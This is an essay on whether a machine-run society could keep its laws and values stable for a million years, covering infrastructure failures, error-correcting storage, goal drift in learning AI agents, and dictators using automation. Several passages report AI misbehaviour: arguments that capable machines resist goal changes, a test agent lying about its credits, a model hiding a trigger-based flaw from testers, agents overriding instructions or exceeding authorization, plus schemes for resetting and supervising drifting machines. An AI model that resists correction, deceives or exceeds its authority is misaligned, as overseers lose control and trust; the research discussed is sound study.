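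**Complexity.** The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and infrastructure. They use the best solutions first, so each addition takes more resources and achieves less, until people gain little from maintaining the system. In Tainter's account the burden comes from solving problems, whereas in the model of Roman and colleagues it grows by itself. Machines could have the same problem. Suppose one layer of inspection robots catches 90% of faults and a second layer catches 90% of the rest. The second layer needs as many resources as the first but catches only a tenth as many faults, and its robots need inspecting too. Machines might be better than Roman officials at abolishing their own jobs, which would weaken Tainter's argument, but they would still have to work out what depended on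 those jobs.

Spreading factories across every continent protects a society against fires and floods, but gives little protection against a design flaw that all the factories share. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. If robots had been responsible for those repairs and had run the same software, they would have crashed too. Using several different designs reduces this danger, but it makes closure (the system's ability to make all its own parts and machines) harder to achieve, because each design needs different ones.

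The general reply to all four problems is that intelligent machines can notice a failure, redesign whatever caused it and rebuild. Human engineers do this all the time, and by definition AGI could do it at least as well. I find this persuasive for slow problems like declining ores, where the machines would have centuries of warning. I find it less persuasive for anything that stops chip production, because the machines need working chips to think, while human engineers could still think after losing every factory. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and no new ones arrived, about 35% would still work after 10 years and 0.5% after 50.

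### Eruptions, impacts and solar storms

Ord's estimate of the risk from natural disasters, about 1 in 10,000 per century, would leave a 37% chance of surviving a million years. He attributed nearly all of that risk to supervolcanic eruptions and put asteroids and comets at only about 1 in a million per century. Large eruptions and impacts kill in much the same way, by throwing up enough dust and other particles to dim the sun for years. Crops fail, and the people and animals that depend on them starve.

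Machines don't need crops, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilization could survive the years of darkness after a large eruption or impact on nuclear power or stored energy. They think it could probably learn to deflect asteroids too. Storing enough energy looks manageable. Humanity uses about 18 trillion watts, and a machine society that ran on 1% of that for five years would need the energy in roughly a billion tons of coal, around a ninth of what the world mines in a year. It would also need power stations that work under falling ash, spare parts on several continents, and a plan for restarting what it had shut down. If those preparations removed the danger from eruptions and left only Ord's figure for impacts, the hazard would be 1 in 100 million per year, which is well within the risk budget for a million years.

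Some natural events are worse for machines than for humans. A solar storm blacked out Quebec for nine hours in March 1989 without hurting anyone directly. A much stronger storm could destroy large transformers across several continents, and a single transformer can take more than a year to replace. Humans lived without electricity for nearly all of their history, but a machine-run society would have to shield its grid or keep enough spares to rebuild it.

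### Growing and steady economies

No economy on Earth can keep increasing its energy use for long. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy calculated the effects of energy use growing at 2.3% a year, which is close to its recent rate and means a tenfold increase each century. In just over 400 years, energy use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all that energy ends up as heat, so the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water at about the same time. Cleaner power stations wouldn't help, because the calculation applies to any source that adds heat. If energy use doubled every year, as output does in Binder's calculation, it would reach the same level in a little over 13 years.

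Settling space would delay the limit on energy use but not remove it. A society that lasts a million years must therefore use energy at a roughly constant rate for almost all of that time, and any industrial explosion would be brief and come at the start.

A fast-growing economy and a steady one need different machines. Energy is one limit on growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day. The panel takes ten days to repay its own energy, which limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow. In a steady economy, a longer payback time matters much less, provided the panel lasts long enough to repay its energy many times over. Durability is also worth more in a steady economy. As Binder discusses in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a fast-growing economy is better served by cheap,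 disposable infrastructure, because resources spent on making a factory last for 50 years could have built several more factories in the meantime.

Growth can also hide the flaws that matter most later. In an economy that doubles every year, half the machines are less than a year old, and only about one in a thousand is older than ten. A defect that destroys machines in their eleventh year would seem minor while growth lasted. Ten years after growth stopped, it would destroy half the machines within a year, unless the society had first tested some machines to the end of their lives.

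## Storing laws and values without error

A society could keep its machines in repair for a million years and still end up under different laws, because the machines that enforce the laws work from a stored copy, and stored copies change. Scribes skip lines, ink fades, and cosmic rays flip bits in computer memory. Finnveden and colleagues count the preservation of information among the most solid parts of their case, and for random errors the mathematics supports them.

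### Texts, networks and minds

The simplest record of a society's values is a text. Writing is why the people who wrote the Bible influence the modern world far more than people who lived before writing, but a text holds little detail. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the Bible's writers didn't record enough of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about moral dilemmas created by later technologies. Someone who wants their opinion on embryo screening, for example, has to argue from passages about other subjects.

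An AI system could record more than a written text can. A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so a copy of the weights also preserves its responses to questions nobody has asked yet. The founders of an institution could spend years discussing difficult cases with such a system and store a large amount of data about themselves alongside it.

A whole-brain emulation would go further. This is a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and answer as that person would. If a new dilemma came up, officials could start the emulation from its original state, explain the situation and ask what it would decide. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, though Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that the technology will arrive soon after AGI.

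MacAskill, in his Forethought essay, compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. But the two could give conflicting answers. They wrote most of *The Federalist* to defend the Constitution, yet in 1791, two years after it took effect, they disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to charter a national bank. Madison thought it didn't, but in 1816, as president, he signed a bill that chartered one. An archive of founders' minds would therefore need rules about whose mind counts, from which year, and who settles disagreements. Storing the minds perfectly would also preserve any mistakes made in scanning them.

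### Majority votes and error-correcting codes

Digital records can be copied more accurately than paintings or spoken traditions because they use only a few distinct values. A slightly weakened 1 is still much closer to a 1 than to a 0, so a machine can restore it exactly. A painter who copies a copy adds further small errors, and nothing in the copy shows which brushstrokes are wrong.

Some bits will still flip completely. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and reset all of them to whatever the majority contains. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between yearly repairs, independently of the others. With five copies, this method fails only if at least three are corrupted in the same year. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance of failure each year is about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000.

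| Copies | Chance per year that most are corrupt | Average time until that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 years |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years |
| 11 | 4.4 in 10 billion | 2.3 billion years |

With 11 copies, the chance of failure over a million years is about 0.04%. The frequency of checks also matters. If someone checked the five copies only every ten years, each would have almost a 10% chance of corruption between repairs, and a majority would be corrupted at the same time about once in 1,300 years.

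Error-correcting codes protect data with less storage than repetition, by adding check bits that each depend on several data bits. The mathematician Richard Hamming's code of 1950 protects four data bits with three check bits, each of which makes the number of ones in a particular group of bits even. If any one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies which one. Repetition would need 12 bits in total to protect four data bits equally well.

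Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem (1948) gives the limit for such codes. If each stored bit flips independently with probability *p*, then each one can carry up to

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of reliable information. C is the channel's capacity. For *p* = 1%, it is about 0.92, so 1,000 bits of law need a little under 1,100 bits of storage. At any rate below capacity, the chance of an error can be as small as one likes, provided that the code works on long enough blocks of data. The theorem doesn't explain how to construct the codes, but Finnveden and colleagues note that the best modern ones come close to the limit.

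When they published the paper on a forum, a reader objected that any fixed amount of redundancy must fail eventually. How much storage would it take to keep a petabyte, a million gigabytes, for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of any error? A petabyte is about one byte for each synapse in a human brain, on the higher estimates. Finnveden and colleagues replied with a rough calculation that used simple repetition. They assumed that each bit of ordinary computer memory has a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on a given day, and that the computer resets every bit to the majority value once a day:

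- With one copy, a given bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years without flipping.
- With three copies, almost every bit survives, but the petabyte would probably still contain a million or so errors.
- With five copies, there is a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte survives without an error.

Finnveden and colleagues then allowed for larger accidents, such as an earthquake or a deleted file, by keeping the whole fivefold record at five sites, for a total of 25 petabytes. If each site had a 0.1% chance of being lost on any given day, and someone replaced it within a day, the chance that at least one site was always working would be 99.96%. The reader wondered whether a society that spent 96% of its storage on redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden and colleagues answered that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers, would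 need this much protection.

The calculation assumes a working civilization that supplies electricity and new hardware. It does not apply to a hard drive left alone for a billion years, because no error-correcting code can help once the whole drive has lost its magnetism.

### Computing with unreliable parts

Unlike a stored text, a stored mind has to run before it can answer anything, and errors can build up as it runs. If a bit passes through 100 logic gates that each flip it 1% of the time, it comes out wrong about 43% of the time, almost as often as a random guess would.

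Von Neumann worked on this problem in lectures in 1952 and published a solution in 1956. His idea was to do every step of a calculation several times on separate hardware and take a majority vote before the next step. The difficulty is that the gates that count the votes make mistakes too. If each of three inputs is wrong with probability *e*, and the voting gate errs with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

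ε + (1 − 2ε)(3e² − 2e³)

The machine carries many parallel copies of each value and repeatedly takes a vote among them. If each gate errs 1% of the time, voting holds the error rate in each copy at about 1.03%, however many steps the calculation has. The machine can read a reliable final answer from all the copies together.

This works only if the gates are reliable enough. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) gives the maximum gate error rate for three-input voting as 1/6, or about 17%. Above that, each vote adds more error than it removes. Von Neumann's scheme had to do general logic as well as voting, and its limit was only about 0.7%.

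Below the limit, the error-correcting overhead per operation grows slowly as a calculation gets longer. Finnveden and colleagues cite von Neumann and a 1990 review by the computer scientist Nicholas Pippenger for the result that a calculation of *w* operations needs about *w* log *w* operations with error correction. If a mind performs 10^15 operations a second, running it for a million years instead of one multiplies *w* by a million but raises the overhead per operation by only about a quarter.

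The overhead can still be large when the parts are unreliable. *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009) cites a comparison of practical methods in which devices with a 1% error rate would need about 1,000-fold redundancy. Real chips are so much more reliable that their calculations rarely need correcting. Voting also takes time. Pippenger proved that a reliable formula built from noisy gates must have a longer chain of gates than one built from perfect gates, as *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010) explains.

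Computation also lacks a settled equivalent of Shannon's theorem. According to *On the Capacity of Noisy Computations* (2011), the information theorist Peter Elias looked for a capacity for noisy computation and got negative results, though these didn't prove that none exists. But a logarithmic overhead is small enough to be practical, so this gap doesn't weaken the case for long-lived records.

### Faults that copies share

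All of these figures assume that errors happen independently, which is the assumption most likely to fail. In a common-cause failure, one event or flaw disables many supposedly independent copies at once. Library Innovation Lab's *Will we ever solve the problem of losing data* (2026) gives four examples: a hacker deletes every copy through the one administrator who controls them, a government orders their destruction, a flawed batch of disks decays at the same time, or the money runs out.

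Suppose the 11 copies from the earlier example also face a one-in-a-million chance each year of a fault that corrupts them all, as they would if one corruption in 10,000 struck every copy at once. Over a million years, the shared fault destroys the record with probability 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%. With 21 copies, or 1,000, the probability is still 63%. Similarly, if an event that destroyed all five sites holding the petabyte occurred once in a billion years on average, the record's chance of surviving that long would fall from above 99.9% to about 37%.

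A second archive that shared no weakness with the first would help far more than extra copies. If each archive had a one-in-a-million chance per year of total loss, and the society could rebuild either from the other within a year, it would lose both in the same year about once in a trillion years. Real archives usually share some weakness. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues) describes a New York data center destroyed in the attacks of September 11, 2001. A backup center across the river took over as planned, but staff couldn't reach it through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually stopped because it couldn't keep running unattended.

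Some common-cause failures are also harder to notice than random ones. Three randomly damaged copies will almost never contain the same wrong sentence, so comparing them exposes the damage. But if a faulty program puts the same wrong sentence into every copy, the comparison finds nothing. The repair system could cause this kind of failure, because it has permission to overwrite every copy. Baker and colleagues recommend both automated repair and more independence between copies, but these aims partly conflict. A society could reduce the conflict by using separately designed repair systems or keeping some copies that no machine can rewrite.

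Physics World describes three candidates for a permanent copy: quartz crystals that lasers write on, a ceramic that its makers claim could last virtually forever, and dried DNA. Such claims deserve caution because manufacturers sold CD-ROMs as lasting 75 to 100 years, but Baker and colleagues cite studies in which they often lasted only two to five. Nobody could directly check that an archive's risk of total loss was one in a million per year, because even with 1,000 such archives, the first failure would take 1,000 years on average.

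Storing minds adds another common-cause failure. Keeping five identical copies of an AI judge would protect its weights from damage, but an argument that fooled one copy would probably fool all five, so a vote among them wouldn't catch the error. A reader of the forum version of *AGI and Lock-in* raised a similar worry that all of a civilization's AIs might share a reasoning flaw. Finnveden and colleagues agreed that this would be an open problem for any society that wanted to keep thinking about its values. Judges with different designs might have different flaws, but they might also have different values.

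### What a perfect copy still needs

Weights are a long list of numbers, and they are useless without the program that says how to combine them and a computer that can run it. The same is true of an emulated mind. This problem seems solvable, since engineers already run programs for obsolete computers by simulating those computers on new ones. An archive could include a plain description of a very simple machine for future engineers to build or simulate. It could also store a million test questions with the original mind's answers. If the revived mind answered any of them differently, the copy or the machine would be faulty.

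A record is also useful only if someone can understand it. Many Egyptian hieroglyphs carved in stone survived in excellent condition, but for more than 1,000 years nobody could read them. Digital records can become unreadable much faster. Baker and colleagues mention photos in undocumented camera formats, which may be impossible to open, and encrypted files whose owners have lost the keys.

Even people who read a text fluently can change what it means in practice. Medieval Jewish scribes known as the Masoretes counted the words and letters of the Hebrew Bible so that copyists could catch mistakes, an early form of error detection. But accurate copying couldn't keep people from applying the laws differently. Deuteronomy cancels debts every seventh year, and according to the Mishnah, the sage Hillel saw that people had stopped lending as the year approached. He introduced a document, the *prosbul*,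 that let lenders collect through a court, so the commandment had much less effect even though its wording stayed the same.

The US Constitution has guaranteed "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court held in 1896 that segregated railway cars were compatible with this clause and in 1954, with the wording unchanged, that segregated public schools were not. The Congress that drafted the clause also funded segregated schools in Washington, so if its members' minds had been archived and the judges of 1954 had been required to consult them, segregation might well have survived. Fixed texts have always allowed this kind of reinterpretation, and storing minds would prevent it, including in cases where most people now think the change was right.

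Stored laws also need someone with power to obey them. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and assembly, yet over the next two years the secret police shot more than 600,000 people without anyone needing to alter the text. In MacAskill's proposal, the AI that holds the constitution would also command the police and army, or the police and army would be machines built to obey it. The law would then be enforced as written, but only for as long as the machines' goals still included enforcing it.

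Storage could guarantee that too if an AI kept its goals in a separate file that learning never altered. Finnveden and colleagues accept that redundancy and error correction would then be enough to preserve the goals. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If an AI's values are like that, any learning about the world may risk changing them.

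## Whether learning machines keep their goals

An archive might preserve a law unchanged for a million years, but the machine that applies the law has to keep learning. A tax inspector needs to understand businesses that didn't exist when the founders wrote the tax code, and a judge needs to find out what happened in each case. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction guarantees only that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. If a learning program changes the machine's goals while running correctly, error correction won't detect the change.

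The danger depends on how the machine holds its goals. A chess program has a short rule that defines checkmate and a separate, much larger part that learns which moves lead there, so it can play a billion games without its goal changing. In today's language models, the same weights hold both the model's knowledge of chemistry and whatever makes it refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, so further training on one can disturb the other. Similarly, a nurse may come to care less about comforting patients after 20 years in a crowded emergency room, without ever having decided to.

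People's values also change with hunger, age, pressure from others, and new information or arguments. Finnveden and colleagues think that developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could reduce or remove these causes. But a governing machine needs new information, and it's hard to let that information improve the machine's work without also letting it change the machine's goals.

### When a goal's concepts stop fitting the world

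A separate goal file would still depend on the part of the machine that learns, because the file has to use concepts. No rule defines health or democracy as completely as the rules of chess define checkmate. As a machine learns more, it may find that one of its concepts was confused or covered several different things.

An agent's goal may refer to things in its ontology, which is its model of what exists. If the agent adopts a better model, the old goal may have no clear meaning in it, and the agent can't plan until it has settled on one. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, a robot doctor with orders to keep each patient's four humours in balance might learn from modern medicine that the humours don't exist. It could do nothing, measure blood and bile anyway, or decide that its makers really wanted healthy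 patients. De Blanc argued that such agents need a well-defined procedure for translating old goals into new models, and he tried some procedures on simple examples.

For a harder case, suppose the founders of a country with 10 million adults order a machine to preserve democracy, which they define as free elections with one vote for every adult. Centuries later, engineers learn to copy minds onto computers. A rich citizen makes 11 million copies of herself, and each one asks for a ballot. The machine could respond in several ways:

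- **Every copy votes.** This follows the definition exactly, and the rich citizen wins every election from then on.
- **Only people with biological bodies vote.** The copies can't take over, but if most of the population eventually moves onto computers, a small minority will rule everyone else.
- **All copies of a person share that person's vote.** Nobody gains power by copying. However, a copy who has lived apart for 40 years, and has come to disagree with the original about everything, gets less than a ten-millionth of a vote.
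- **Nobody may copy a mind.** Counting votes stays simple, but the machine has banned something that the founders never considered.

In the founders' world, the rule of one vote per person gave everyone an equal say and stopped the rich from buying extra votes. It could do both because making a new voter took two parents and about 18 years. Once voters can be copied easily, giving every copy a vote lets the rich buy votes by making copies, while denying copies a vote means that not everyone has an equal say. The stored definition contains nothing about which purpose matters more.

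If the machine chooses shared votes, it may have drifted from its goal or applied the goal sensibly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs of drift. The new judgment may plainly contradict what the original machine said it wanted. An earlier, less-informed version, given an accurate summary, may be confident that the later version has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken. Or the judgment may depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the machine heard the arguments.

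The first two signs would reveal a machine that abolished elections, but they wouldn't settle whether copies should vote. A judge who hears first about the rich citizen might deny copies the vote, while a judge who hears first about a copy who has worked and paid taxes for 40 years might grant it. That would show the third sign, but correcting it would be difficult because the original goal didn't cover copies, so neither ruling would contradict it.

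### Whether a machine would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), gave a reason to expect capable machines to resist changes to their goals. A machine that wants to preserve elections judges every plan by its effect on elections, including any plan to change what it wants. If it stopped caring about elections, it would do less to protect them, so its present goals give it a reason to resist the change. The same reasoning works for almost any goal. Both writers allowed exceptions, such as a machine changing its goals to make itself a more trustworthy partner in a deal.

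The argument explains why a machine would want to keep its goals, but it doesn't show that the machine can. A religious student may dread losing her faith and still lose it over several years of reading, because no single book looks dangerous. A machine whose goals are spread throughout its mind may also be unable to predict which lessons will change them.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that evolved creatures have many separate preferences rather than one overriding goal. Different situations trigger different preferences, such as a dislike of bitter food or fear at the sound of a cracking twig. He argues that a flexible intelligence has to work this way, because a machine that checked every possible step against a single goal would have more possibilities to examine than any computer could handle. He concludes that AI systems won't all converge on seeking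 power and protecting themselves.

If he's right, machine values are less likely to last, because a machine with a shifting balance of preferences has no single goal to protect. But his conclusion seems too strong. Humans have mixed and inconsistent values, yet most parents would refuse a pill that would make them stop loving their children. A machine could also use rules of thumb to narrow its options and then check only the important decisions against a fixed goal.

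A machine may also have to build its own replacement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They imagined an agent that takes an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, so it must first prove that whatever T proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, prevents this:

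If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

A system that could prove that everything it proves is true could prove any statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent agent can prove that a successor's proofs are sound if the successor uses a weaker system, and that successor can do the same for one with a still weaker system, but this can continue for only a finite number of successors.

The chain could be very long, though. If the founders started with a system 100,000 levels above the weakest acceptable one, and each replacement used up one level, a replacement every ten years would take a million years to exhaust them. The larger problem is that nobody can prove anything like this about a neural network. Engineers judge a new model by testing it, and some tests are impossible to run. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a machine that behaves well until it is given the factors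 of a particular enormous number. The machine could check the factors instantly by multiplying them, but its testers couldn't find them. They would have to look inside the machine for the plan, or supervise it whenever it received an input unlike any in its tests.

### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers can already look for drift in AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models each manage a simulated stock portfolio. They told each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails from clients and staff then pushed the agent towards the other goal, but none contained an order to switch. A drift score of 0 meant that the agent invested as much of its budget in line with its goal as it did without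 this pressure, and 1 meant maximum drift. Each score was an average of 20 runs.

When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to seek profit ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of vague instructions, since a human manager would also consider clients' complaints.

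Agents had more trouble when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest versions it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, the drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests agents were copying their earlier behavior, though most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

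Newer models drift less in the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested seven of them and found essentially no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when given the portfolio and message history of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test. A machine-run society would create this situation whenever a new official took over an old one's files, so a better successor could still inherit its predecessor's mistakes. An agent that resists drift would also keep a goal its builders had got wrong, and Menon and colleagues warn that such agents may be harder to correct.

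A machine can also have goals from its training that conflict with its written instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a series of 12 tasks, with ten runs of each experiment. In one experiment, the instructions put speed ahead of security, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. When the two priorities were swapped, it drifted very little. The other two agents mostly kept to the instructions either way. In a separate experiment, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting privacy, so the direction of drift depends on the model.

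GPT-5 mini's refusal to write insecure code suggests that training may gradually override a written constitution. Many people would prefer an agent that refuses, but this is a warning for a founder who wants the constitution to last.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five versions of a simulated town for 15 days. Each version had ten agents and the same laws against theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents could vote on new laws, and they died if they ran out of energy.

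| Models in the town | Alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No violence, theft or arson; 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes accumulated throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; everyone dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but no votes |
| All four models | 3 | Many crimes early on, then few |

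The peaceful Claude town also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent begged others for credits and said it had none left while its account still held some. The Grok agents broke the law in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on its neighbors. They think Claude agents drifted the other way, but the evidence is a rise from no violations to three in 8,168 actions.

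The experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers work for the company that built the simulation, and they used cheaper models. They report only one representative run of each town, though they say the general pattern held in repeats. The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that testing a machine on its own shows how it will behave in a population.

Amaral and Aschheim (2025) propose in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* that as AI systems become more capable, their goals and preferences will settle and become hard to change, much as a person's character does after adolescence. To explore this hypothesis, they trained four small models to behave like a cautious scientist and measured how consistently each one refused requests under different prompts meant to sway it. In one model, the score rose from 47% to 64% within 20 training steps, but by step 75 it had fallen most of the way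 back. In another, it rose from 17% to over 80%, partly because the model had started adding more disclaimers.

These results show that training can change behavior quickly, but not that the change lasts. They also don't show that large models consolidate without anyone trying to make them, which is a prediction Amaral and Aschheim list as untested. If the hypothesis is right, machines might keep their goals more easily than the drift experiments suggest, but those goals could be accidents of training.

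In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents went beyond what they were authorized to do, although an agent can do that without any change in its goals.

None of this comes close to testing a machine over centuries. Suppose ten agents ran for 15 days, or 150 agent-days in total, and none drifted. The usual 95% upper limit on the daily risk would be 3/150, or 2%, and at that rate the average agent would still drift within two months. To show that the risk was within the million-year budget of 7 in 10 million per year, researchers would need about 4.3 million machine-years without a failure. They could run 4.3 million copies for one year, but they would miss any drift that comes from more than a year of accumulated learning.

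### What an institution could do about drift

The goals of individual machines could drift without changing the goals of the whole institution. Finnveden and colleagues describe several ways to organize the machines so that drift in some of them does little harm.

For a difficult or important case, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original judge and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also start many copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them discuss their answers. The main drawback is that the copies would need educating. A judge from the year 2100 would need little help with a dispute in 2110, but by the year 12,100 it might need years of schooling, and its goals could drift with each lesson. Whoever wrote the briefings would also have a lot of influence over the verdict, and the institution couldn't test every possible briefing, since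 even ten arguments can be put in 3.6 million orders.

A government could reset machines with routine jobs to a tested state every night. Suppose it has a million such machines, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of drifting from its goals on any day. After ten years without resets, about 3,600 would have drifted. With nightly resets, an average of one would drift each day and be restored that night. But resets erase what a machine has learned, which rules out frequent resets for a machine researcher that needs months to understand a problem. Each reset would also restore any flaw in the tested state.

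Resetting a machine can fail to restore its earlier behavior if its memory survives. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, found this in a small experiment with one family of models and five tasks. An agent's description of itself originally told it to be careful. Tallam changed the description to make the agent quick and decisive, let it build up memories of users who liked fast answers, and then restored the old description. The agent's decisiveness score had risen from 2.0 to 7.0 and fell only to 5.4 after the reset, so about 68% of the change remained. But users really had asked for fast answers, so some of the apparent drift may have been the agent learning what they wanted.

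Memories can also influence decisions to which they are irrelevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or care with money, and then set them tasks to which those traits didn't apply. The agents chose worse settings for their tools between 38% and 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. An institution that relied on resets would have to erase or check these memories too, and would lose some of what made an experienced official useful.

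Some machines, such as those doing research, can't be reset often. They could work under copies of themselves that had spent much less time on the subject. These supervisors would have to approve each new design or idea. They wouldn't understand everything, but they could block anything clearly catastrophic. Review takes time and labor, and supervisors may reject good ideas they don't understand. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem in current systems, where agents that check other agents' work often reject answers that already meet the goal. Over centuries, wrongly approving changes would matter more, because a supervisor looking for catastrophes might approve many small changes that together amount to a new set of values.

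Majority votes among machines with slightly different histories would remove random drift, but every decision would have to be made several times. As with identical copies of an AI judge, voting doesn't protect against an argument that persuades most of the machines. The near-unanimous votes in the Claude town also suggest that copies of one model may agree too easily.

Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that one central group of judges could interpret the institution's goals. Other machines would only have to aim for whatever the judges would recommend, and ask when they were unsure. Supervisors could check that more easily than loyalty to a complicated set of values, and distant offices would be less likely to develop conflicting interpretations. But a mistake by the judges would spread throughout the institution, so they would need to come from several sources and settle their differences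 before anyone acted on a ruling.

Finnveden and colleagues think these methods together would more likely than not let an institution practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to eliminate. That seems plausible for random drift, and for machines with narrow jobs that testers can specify in advance. It is less convincing for a broad goal in a changing world, because all the methods give power to machines with less experience of the present. In a case like the copied voters, restoring the original machine would not give a better answer.

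Some of the methods would also be cruel if used on human minds. If the machines can suffer, repeatedly waking, testing and erasing them could be a moral catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that some machines might not be harmed and that unscrupulous rulers might use the methods anyway.

### Avoiding new questions, or answering them alike

The institution could instead prevent hard questions from arising. If judges kept disagreeing about a subject, it could choose a safe but mediocre policy and stop all discussion of the subject. It could train simple AI systems to recognize troublesome arguments and keep them away from the other machines. At the extreme, it could end philosophy. Even an incoherent set of values might then survive, because nobody would discover the incoherence.

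Finnveden and colleagues think that technology alone is unlikely to change a machine's values, but a very cautious institution could also stop inventing things. If the machine in charge of democracy had banned research on copying minds, it would never have had to decide who votes. But a society that halted technology too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable, and one that halted philosophy could never correct its founders' moral mistakes. Such bans would not prevent every surprise, since eruptions and droughts would still create new dilemmas. The simple systems that filtered ideas might also miss a dangerous argument in an unfamiliar form.

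The values of an institution that allowed reflection might converge with those of every other reflective institution. This could happen if there are moral truths that careful thinkers eventually discover. It could also happen through evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents who reason alike in distant parts of the universe should compromise with one another's values even if they cannot communicate. Finnveden and colleagues accept that convergence would make part of their case false, because a wide variety of values could then remain stable only in institutions that refused to pursue certain questions. They hope such institutions would be rare.

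Philosophers have argued about ethics for more than 2,000 years without agreeing, but this is only weak evidence that machines able to think for millions of years and compare their reasoning in detail would also fail to converge on the same ethical views. If they did converge, a dictator who wanted his values to last would have to forbid his officials from thinking too carefully about those values.

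## Ruling without human supporters

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who can change their minds, unlike a machine official that kept its goals for centuries. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready to stop them, but the commanders let the march go ahead, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament, but the officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

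People without guns can also refuse to support a ruler. Charles I ruled England without Parliament for 11 years, but he had to recall it in 1640 because he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors use the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a ruler needs. In a dictatorship it may be only a few hundred officers and party officials, and the ruler usually keeps their loyalty with money and privileges. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites their work and argues that automation could free a dictator from this coalition. Drones and robots built to always follow orders could put down an uprising without officers' help. If machines also ran the farms and factories, the dictator wouldn't need taxpayers either.

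Insiders are the main danger to most dictators. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32. If automation had prevented all 205 insider removals and changed nothing else, the risk of losing power unconstitutionally would still have been about a third of what it was. That is thousands of times too high for a regime meant to last a million years.

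A ruler could gain a lot of security without replacing every human supporter. If holding the capital takes 10,000 police and machines can do the work of 9,900, the ruler needs only 100 reliable people, and 100 fanatics are much easier to find than 10,000.

### Coups that need few people

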